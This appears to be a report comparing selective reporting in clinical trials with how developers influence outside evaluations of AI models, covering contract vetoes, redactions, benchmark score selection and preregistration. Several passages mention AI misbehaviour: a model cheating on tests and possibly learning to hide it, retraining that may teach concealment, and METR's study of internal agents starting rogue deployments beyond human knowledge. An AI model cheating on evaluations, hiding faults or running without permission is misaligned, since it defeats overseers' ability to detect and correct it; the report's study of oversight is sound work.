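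Comparing tests within one company would be more informative. If a developer gave outsiders a week and basic tools to look for dangerous programming skills, but a month and its best tools to produce a programming score for a launch page, immature methods would not explain the difference. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some ways of tilting a drug trial have no close counterpart in a danger test. A drug company can give patients too much of a rival's drug, but in most danger tests the evaluator compares the model with a fixed threshold instead of a rival. A similar tactic would work better in marketing, where a developer could run a competitor's model with poor tools. Choosing patients who will respond well is also hard to replicate, except in studies that compare people working with and without AI. A sponsor that watches the data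 can stop a drug trial while its drug is ahead, whereas a release date can end a danger test before a failure appears, even if nobody has looked at the results.

AI developers can also retrain a model after an outside test and release it within weeks, whereas a drug company can't alter a drug after its trial and sell it on the strength of the old results. Retraining may fix a fault the test found, or it may only teach the model to hide it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

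## Do developers influence what outside evaluators publish?

Contracts often let developers review an outside evaluator's report before it is published, and some have let them block it. No case of a developer blocking a report seems to be public. But METR has admitted that wanting to stay on good terms with developers affected some of what it chose to publish. It has also published findings that a developer had good reason to dislike.

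### Who has the last word

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract clause requiring its written approval doesn't list grounds for refusal. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of its unreleased models and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. An evaluator that found a serious fault in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's permission to mention it.

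Another of the printed extracts is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't cover research results from a version of the model that anyone can use. An evaluator with these terms could repeat its test after the release and publish without approval. That exemption wouldn't help with a helpful-only version, which the public never gets, and two years is a long wait when developers replace their models within months.

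METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 gives some idea of what evaluators leave out. Lucas Sato, answering readers for METR on the forum LessWrong, said the redactions were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He said none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

Kasenda and colleagues found that many drug companies have similar powers. OpenAI has been more open about its terms than most of those companies were, because it published extracts without anyone having to request them from an ethics committee.

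Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review of one part of its August 2026 risk report. On 15 October it announced different terms for six METR employees who would work inside the company. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over what this team publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what it thinks of the redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

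Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank can't refuse examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it.

| Arrangement | Could the developer block the text? | What could it redact? | What could the evaluator say about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
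| OpenAI's printed contract terms, 2025 | Yes, by withholding approval | No limit stated | Not stated |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw earlier | Any non-public information about itself | METR flagged those it judged highly relevant |
| METR's review of 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part | METR reported that there were none |
| METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 | No such right stated | Any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |
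| Anthropic's terms for embedded METR staff, October 2026 | No | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Also whether METR considers them justified |

The November assessment came out after the October announcement of the new terms, but Anthropic had broader redaction rights over it than those terms allow. METR's access for that project began on 12 August, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), so an older agreement probably applied. The assessment is therefore a poor guide to how the new terms will work.

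### The Frontier Risk Report

The best-documented case of a developer's influence on publication is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, because METR described its own compromises. With Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, METR assessed whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

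METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information after reading their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

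The companies still had a good deal of influence before that point, because any of them could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the disclosure of its information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to take part publicly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the process and left.

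Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR said it knew of no other important redactions, but even if that is accurate, readers may have a less vivid picture than METR had.

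METR wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this reliance affected the design of the process and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", though it stands by its conclusions.

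Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good editing. It becomes a bias if the evaluator would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered the company. Suppose METR had 20 minor observations about a company, ten flattering and ten unflattering, all equally well supported. If it dropped four of the unflattering ones, readers would see ten good points and six bad ones, even though every sentence would be true. METR didn't say how many claims it left out, or whether it held favourable claims to the same standard, so nobody outside METR can estimate the effect.

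METR takes no fees from AI companies, so the pressure it described came from depending on them for access. It was planning a similar exercise for late 2026 and would need companies to agree again. METR's account is good evidence that such dependence changes an evaluator's decisions about process and wording, but not that METR would have reached a different main conclusion without it.

Other evaluators may make the same compromises without disclosing them, so it would be a mistake to trust METR less than an organisation that has never described how it handles its relationships with developers.

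### Unwelcome findings that METR published

On 20 October 2026, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

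Anthropic could have vetoed this review but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes and improved some of their methods in response to Anthropic's comments, but they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR published its original review along with an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make, and explained the differences in an appendix. Readers could see the criticism as it stood before Anthropic responded. That is harder when a developer and its reviewer revise their documents together, as Anthropic and METR did during METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).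 Agreement between the finished documents may hide a disagreement that the two organisations settled during revision.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disputed a more specific judgement, because METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

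So an evaluator that depends on a developer for access can criticise it in public, even when the developer holds a veto. It is much harder to know how often a veto, or the threat of one, prevents criticism, because the public never sees the criticism that was prevented. METR is also in an unusually strong position because it has many donors and is well known, so a developer that blocked its report or stopped working with it would risk bad publicity. A small firm that earns half its income from one developer might behave differently. In October and November, METR also agreed with Anthropic on the main question, that catastrophic risk was low. A harder test would be a report, finished a week before a planned launch, that found the model too dangerous to release.

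### Publishing a verdict without the evidence

Developers can also remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions without changing the conclusions themselves. Anthropic's redactions in March 2026 were modest. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its own report.

The redactions in METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic were much more extensive and removed most of the evidence behind its main conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

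Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White said the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

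Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because evidence about how AI speeds up research could show a rival what to copy, and Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for the industry to slow down. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's competitive position, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it.

The redactions don't seem to have made the findings milder. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic broadly agrees. METR also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of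 two. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording accurately stated the central estimate, but it sounded more certain than the private document did. Readers learned about the difference only because an outsider had seen both versions and was free to mention it. Chan and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy when they compared trial protocols with published papers.

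Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She works at METR but was giving her own views. She accepts that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust an evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can hardly tell whether it investigated well, and a developer can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

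Cotra also wants these reports to describe each developer's safety work in enough detail for other developers to copy it. Anthropic, however, made its redactions to remove information that would help other developers. The two aims may be compatible when a report covers how a company monitors its models, because the public has little to fear from better monitoring at a rival. They conflict when it covers how fast AI is speeding up research, because much of the evidence of danger may also help developers go faster.

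Cotra concedes that full transparency is impossible. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation of confidential evidence without making the evidence public. Readers would still have to trust people to whom the developer had given access.

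### Two cases from public benchmarks

The clearest numbers on selective disclosure in AI come from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking on which developers want high scores. Visitors to the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few developers privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

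Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues submitted one of their own models twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. Suppose that luck gives the scores of identical models a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 27 would then come out about 20 points too high on average:

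expected excess ≈ 2.0 × 10 = 20 points

Meta's versions were not identical, so the highest scorer was probably better than most of the others as well as luckier. A drug company that tries 27 molecules and develops the best one is doing normal research, but it misleads readers if it reports the result that led it to choose that molecule as if it came from a fresh trial. New votes on the chosen model after its release would gradually remove the effect of luck.

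Some members of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. In a related case, Meta had advertised a high rank for a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to appeal to voters and was not the version it released for download. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules afterward, but they continued to allow private testing before release.

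In the other case, a developer's funding was hidden, but no scores are known to have been withheld. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

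Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This result doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false, because the model version, computing budget and set of problems all differed.

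Epoch has since been more open about OpenAI's role and has kept some problems private. When OpenAI commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, for example, Epoch withheld 20 of them from the company. A model trained on the problems its developer could see should do noticeably worse on the withheld ones, so outsiders can partly check for such training without relying on the developer's promise.

### How close is this to selective reporting in trials?

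The closest parallel is Chatbot Arena, where developers ran many tests, saw the results, and chose which to make public. The main difference is that developers want high scores on Chatbot Arena and low scores on tests for dangerous abilities. The equivalent for those tests would be to commission several outside evaluations and publish only the most reassuring one, and nobody has documented a developer doing that.

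FrontierMath is more like the drug papers that didn't disclose the sponsor's contractual rights. Epoch's terms kept readers from knowing about a conflict of interest, but no one has shown that a result was withheld. The studies of trial contracts could only raise the suspicion that researchers soften a paper to keep working with the company that will read it, but METR itself confirmed that a mild form of this happened with the Frontier Risk Report.

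The most serious problem with the antidepressant trials was that some were never published. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished ones only because the FDA had a list of the trials that companies began.

There is no public list of the outside evaluations of AI models that have been started. Suppose developers publish ten evaluations in a year and eight are reassuring. If evaluators started no others, 80% of the results were reassuring. If evaluators started 20 and the ten unpublished ones were all alarming, 40% were. The public would see the same ten reports in both cases.

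METR lists its publications by date, including five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The list doesn't show how many reviews METR began and abandoned. Such cases are hard to count from outside, even if there are very few, because contracts can be confidential and evaluators can withdraw without announcing it.

Some evaluations never begin because the developer refuses. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A refusal should be counted separately from a suppressed report, because there is no result to hide. But both can leave the public without test results, and readers would find it hard to tell which had happened if no journalist had looked into it.

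A researcher could count the outside tests for which only the developer's summary appeared by listing every outside test that developers mention in their system cards and checking which evaluators later published their own reports. The count would be partial because it would miss tests that developers never mentioned, which are the most likely to have gone badly.

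## Have preregistration and registries made clinical trials more reliable?

Registration has made missing trials and switched endpoints much easier to find. It has probably made published results less favorable to the treatments being tested, but the evidence comes mostly from comparing trials before and after the rules changed, when medicine was changing in other ways too. Many researchers still register late, switch endpoints or fail to post their results, and the US government has rarely taken formal action against them.

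### How registration works

Before a trial begins, its sponsor or lead researcher registers it by filling in an entry on a public website. The US National Library of Medicine runs the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Each entry there must state the trial's purpose, design and locations, whether it is recruiting, who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The registry keeps old versions of each entry, so a reader can check which primary outcome the researchers had named when the first patient enrolled.

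Veeva's *Posting of basic results of clinical trials* reproduces the registry entry for an experiment on reminding researchers to post overdue results. The entry states the hypothesis that an email reminder will increase the share who post them. Suppose the emails had made no difference to posting but had prompted many researchers to update their contact details. The team could still have reported this, but any reader could have seen from the entry that it wasn't what they set out to test.

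A registry entry works as a dated plan only if it is specific and researchers file it before they know the results. If an entry lists its outcome only as "depression at eight weeks", researchers can choose among several rating scales after seeing the data. A full protocol would normally prevent this, but protocols are often missing from the registry. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2024), which looked at one class of diabetes drugs, found no protocol, analysis plan or similar document for 87% of the trials.

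Registration also puts the trial on a public list, so outsiders can ask the sponsor about missing results.

### Who has to register and report

*Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that early compliance with the US registry was incomplete. It also describes two scandals over hidden harms that strengthened the case for stricter rules. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over its suppression of results showing that the antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics later accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that painkillers such as Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks.

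| Year | Rule | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | US law creating the registry, which opened in 2000 | Registration of trials on serious or life-threatening diseases | No duty to post results |
| 2005 | Leading medical journals' condition for publication | Registration before the first patient enrols | No hold over trials that nobody submits to a journal |
| 2007 | US law | Registration of more kinds of trial, and summary results within a year | Disagreement over which trials it covered |
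| 2017 | US regulation | Clearer definitions of who must report, and when | Most registered studies fall outside it |

The journals' rule had no legal force, but researchers who wanted to publish in a leading journal had to follow it. It had little effect on companies that preferred not to publish. The 2007 law filled this gap by requiring sponsors to post results in the registry, whether or not a journal published them. Sponsors have one year from the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement for the primary endpoint.

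The regulation that clarified the law took ten years to come into force, and the first trial results under it were due in January 2018. The duty still doesn't cover the earliest drug trials, studies of behavioural treatments, or studies that only observe patients. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* that the duty applies to less than 15% of studies that began between 2017 and 2023. Companies seeking approval for a new product can also apply to report later.

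### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence that registration changes results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood vessel disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US public body, was the main funder, and each trial had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year.

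| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Kaplan and Irvin think registration may have contributed because researchers could no longer measure many outcomes and then present the most successful one as the main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't name a primary outcome, whereas all 25 later ones did. In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their main result afterwards, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier 57%. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that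 the earlier researchers chose their outcomes this way.

Some rival explanations fit the data poorly. The later trials didn't use tougher comparators, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Increased publication of failures can't explain much of the very large drop in positive results either, because researchers had published 88% of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin looked for. A shortage of promising new drugs seems unlikely, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.

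The trials' endpoints also changed, but that can't explain most of the drop. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a surrogate primary endpoint, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Surrogates are often easier to improve, but the drop also appears among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

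Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Patients' ordinary care had improved, which leaves less room for an added treatment to help, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the trend. The NHLBI had also become more involved. Researchers initiated most of the earlier trials themselves, but the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones.

The dates are a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so most of them probably started unregistered. Only one of those 18 found a benefit. Their researchers might have registered partway through, before seeing the results, which could still have committed them to an endpoint. But the same pattern would appear if trial design had improved during the 1990s for some other reason. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones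 were registered before publication, so Kaplan and Irvin couldn't compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

Large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reports a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials (28%). The 8% rate in the later heart trials is lower than that, but the 57% rate in the earlier ones is further from it.

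The trials Kaplan and Irvin reviewed are also weak evidence about sponsors. Companies gave some money or supplied the drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, but a public institute was the main funder and often helped to run them. Too few of the earlier papers disclosed company support to allow a fair comparison. Kaplan and Irvin warn that their conclusions may not apply to company-sponsored trials. Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect shrank after the journals' 2005 rule is more relevant, though it also comes from a before-and-after comparison.

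### Switched endpoints in leading journals

Registration doesn't stop researchers from switching endpoints. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with a protocol from before the trial or, if they couldn't find one, with the registry entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so Goldacre and colleagues counted only undeclared changes.

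The researchers had specified 97 primary outcomes in advance, and the papers reported 74 of them (76%) correctly. In 13 trials, at least one primary outcome was missing from the paper. The papers also left out 45% of the secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, more than five per trial.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had a discrepancy that called for a correction, though a single undeclared minor outcome was enough to count. The missing primary outcomes in 19% of trials are more serious. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the typical study found a discrepancy in a primary outcome in 31% of trials. They didn't measure whether the changes made treatments look better, but eight of the reviewed studies looked at the effect on statistical significance and found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in about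 half of the trials.

Chan and colleagues found major discrepancies in 62% of Danish trials from the mid-1990s, before registration was common. The lower figure in the review might be partly due to registration, but the samples and methods differ too much to be sure.

Goldacre and colleagues also tested whether the journals would correct the record. They sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* together received only seven letters and published them all online.

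Some editors defended their decisions. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect a study's main results. Readers can't assess that judgement if the paper doesn't mention the change, though an editor may well be right that a particular outcome is trivial, and a long list of minor outcomes can make a paper hard to read. Some editors also considered protocols more reliable than registry entries, but Goldacre and colleagues could find a public protocol that predated the trial for only 29 of the 67 trials.

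Checking a trial took between one and seven hours. A journal could check every trial it publishes, with little work compared with running the trial. Without such checks, a preregistered plan helps mainly the few readers who look it up.

### Late registration and missing results

Researchers often register a trial after it has begun. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) examined 1,091 trials with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Only 64% were registered before they started, although the journals had made this a condition of publication about a decade earlier.

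A late entry still adds the trial to the registry, but it can't prove what the researchers originally planned. Late registration can also bias the registry, because if researchers wait until they know whether a trial is worth publishing, the failures may never appear. Many of Kaplan and Irvin's older trials now have registry entries, but those entries date from after the results came out. Readers therefore need to check when an entry was made as well as whether it exists.

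Many trials are missing results even though they were properly registered. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials due to report under the 2017 regulation by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (41%) and late for another 964. The remaining 1,523 (36%) had no results in the registry. The rate of on-time reporting had stopped improving in mid-2018.

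After adjusting for other features of the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-government sponsors. A likely reason is that large companies have staff whose job is to file such reports, as Tidmarsh points out in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*. The US government reported its own trials on time least often, at 31%.

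But overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. Companies might report routinely while withholding a few results they dislike. Some of the missing trials may also belong to companies that have closed. DeVito and colleagues didn't know what the missing results were, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

A trial with no results in the registry may still have a journal article. For the California trials, researchers had posted results in the registry for 46%, but had reported results somewhere for 81% within five years. Under a similar European rule, sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of 7,274 trials whose results were due, according to a study summarised in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Wonder, 2018).

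Compliance in the United States seems to have improved only slightly since 2019. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be legally required to report results had none in the registry, compared with the 36% that DeVito and colleagues had found. The two figures may not be comparable, because the FDA didn't disclose which period it had examined, as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). A 2025 study co-written by Tidmarsh, who directed the FDA's drug centre, found that reporting rates rose after the 2017 regulation but that many trials still broke the rules.

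The legal duty to post results probably makes some difference. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 completed diabetes drug trials that the law covered (89%), and for 177 of the 687 that it didn't (26%). The published comparison gives 22% for the second group because it divides the 177 by all 811 trials. The gap is large either way, but the law mostly covers later-stage trials of regulated products, whose sponsors may be better at paperwork and more likely to report anyway.

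### Reminders, warning letters and fines

The email experiment in the registry example is the best-designed evidence on how to get results posted. Maruani and colleagues published it in 2014, and *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* summarises the findings. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the experiment covered phase IV trials, which test treatments already on sale, that had finished recruiting and had at least one site in the United States. The experiment randomly assigned researchers to receive an email reminder or no reminder. Six months later, results had been posted for 24% of the trials in the reminder group and 14% in the other.

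Ten reminders therefore produced about one extra set of results. That is a useful gain for so little effort, but three-quarters of the reminded researchers still hadn't posted anything. In March 2026 the FDA sent messages about more than 3,000 trials. If those work as well as the 2014 emails, they would add about 300 sets of results within six months.

The FDA's warning notices seem to work better. The agency first sends a preliminary notice, which gives the sponsor a chance to fix the problem. In December 2023, Califf, who then led the agency, reported in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that more than 90% of over 100 preliminary notices had led sponsors to comply. All five sponsors that had received a formal notice had also complied. The FDA had no comparison group, and it chose which sponsors to warn. But only 14% of the researchers who got no email in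 the 2014 experiment posted results within six months, so it is unlikely that most of the warned sponsors were about to report anyway.

The FDA has sent very few warnings compared with the number of missing results. By mid-2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties listed only eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that the agency sent two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

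The law also allows fines, currently up to $14,724 per trial per day according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025), so a sponsor could in principle owe about $5.4 million for one year's delay. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes how the FDA, when campaigners petitioned it, agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to start imposing fines. Califf's figures show that few sponsors ignore letters, which is a reasonable argument for relying on them and an even better one for sending more.

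Outsiders can also apply pressure, because the list is public. The Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* ranks US sponsors by how well they comply, and explains that it does so because the FDA doesn't track compliance publicly. In Europe, a similar tracker and a campaign led policymakers to demand changes from research institutions, which then quickly improved their ability to report. Nobody can separate the tracker's effect from the campaign's, but the campaigners would have had a much weaker case without a list of missing trials.

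### Accepting a study before its results exist

Some journals offer a stronger form of preregistration called a registered report. Researchers submit their question and methods before they collect data, when reviewers can still ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This gives researchers less reason to hunt for a significant result, since they don't need one to get published.

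*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. A 96% success rate is hard to believe because researchers would need to be right almost every time they tested an idea, and their studies would need to be large enough to detect nearly every true effect.

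The difference doesn't measure how much bias the format removes, because researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer registered reports for testing ideas they doubt, or for repeating an earlier study they suspect was wrong, and those studies would fail more often in any format. Scheel and colleagues call less publication bias and fewer false positives "a plausible factor", and their data don't support a much stronger claim. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, wrote that there was still little evidence on whether the format worked as intended, and set out to compare registered reports with closely matched standard ones.

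It is also unclear how well the format would restrain a company. Although the journal promises to publish the paper, the sponsor may not have promised to finish the study or submit the results. A company with a contractual veto over publication could still withdraw a disappointing trial, though the journal would know which trial was missing.

### Which parts have evidence behind them?

The strongest evidence is for reminders, the simplest measure, but the experiment measured whether researchers posted results, not whether those results were accurate. The best evidence on accuracy comes from studies of the dated plan, and those studies have much weaker designs.

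| Component | Best evidence | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plan | Fewer positive heart trials after 2000, and a smaller sponsorship effect in psychiatry after 2005 | Weak to moderate: before-and-after comparisons |
| Public list | Outsiders used it to count 1,523 unreported trials | Strong for finding missing results, untested for preventing bias |
| Legal duty to report | More reporting where the duty applies, and after the 2017 regulation | Weak to moderate: no random assignment |
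| Reminders | Results posted for 24% of trials with a reminder and 14% without | Strong: a randomised experiment, with a modest effect |
| Official warning letters | More than 90% of preliminary notices led to compliance | Weak: no comparison group |
| Fines | None, because the FDA has listed no fines | No evidence |
| Acceptance before results | 44% positive results, compared with 96% in standard papers | Weak: researchers chose the format, and the field was psychology |

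A randomised test of preregistration would now be difficult in medicine, because leaving half the trials unregistered would break journals' rules and, in many cases, the law. But a journal could randomly choose half of its submitted trials to compare with their registry entries before publication, handle the other half as usual, and then count how many switched endpoints appeared in each group.

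## Would preregistration and a public registry work for AI evaluations?

Evaluators could preregister many AI tests, and a few research teams already have. But there seems to be no public registry of the tests that developers commission, and nobody has shown that preregistration makes AI evaluations more accurate. Most practical objections have reasonable answers. The bigger problem is that a registry can't stop a developer from openly commissioning a weak test.

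### Plans and reporting standards so far

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an internal form of preregistration. Before staff get access to a model, they write and approve an experiment plan and a draft of the report. The plan covers tasks, scoring, baselines and the kind of headline claims they expect to make. It leaves out the final prompts because staff can tune those only once they have the model. AISI does this mainly to save time and catch mistakes. The paper doesn't mention publishing the plans, and without them outsiders can't compare a plan with the final report.

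*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out the most detailed public procedure for preregistering AI evaluations. Evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and analysis, and file a time-stamped plan before they collect data. They later add a final report explaining any departures from the plan. They can make the plan public or show it only to a trusted third party. Carro and colleagues admit that the procedure does not suit very short timelines or purely exploratory work. They also leave it to others to build the repository it would need.

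*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for licensed evaluators. The evaluator would record the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. It would have to justify later changes and separate planned tests from exploratory ones in its report. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a developer couldn't get a clean result by withholding information.

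Public institutes from nine countries and the European Union agreed on looser guidance in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to record any changes they make to prompts or scoring between runs, why they made them, and how the results were affected. An evaluator who followed this rule couldn't secretly try five prompts and report only the most convenient one. However, the guidance covers only automatically scored tests. It leaves out red teaming, studies of people using AI, and most of the detail on testing agents, which the network plans to address next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

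The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest.

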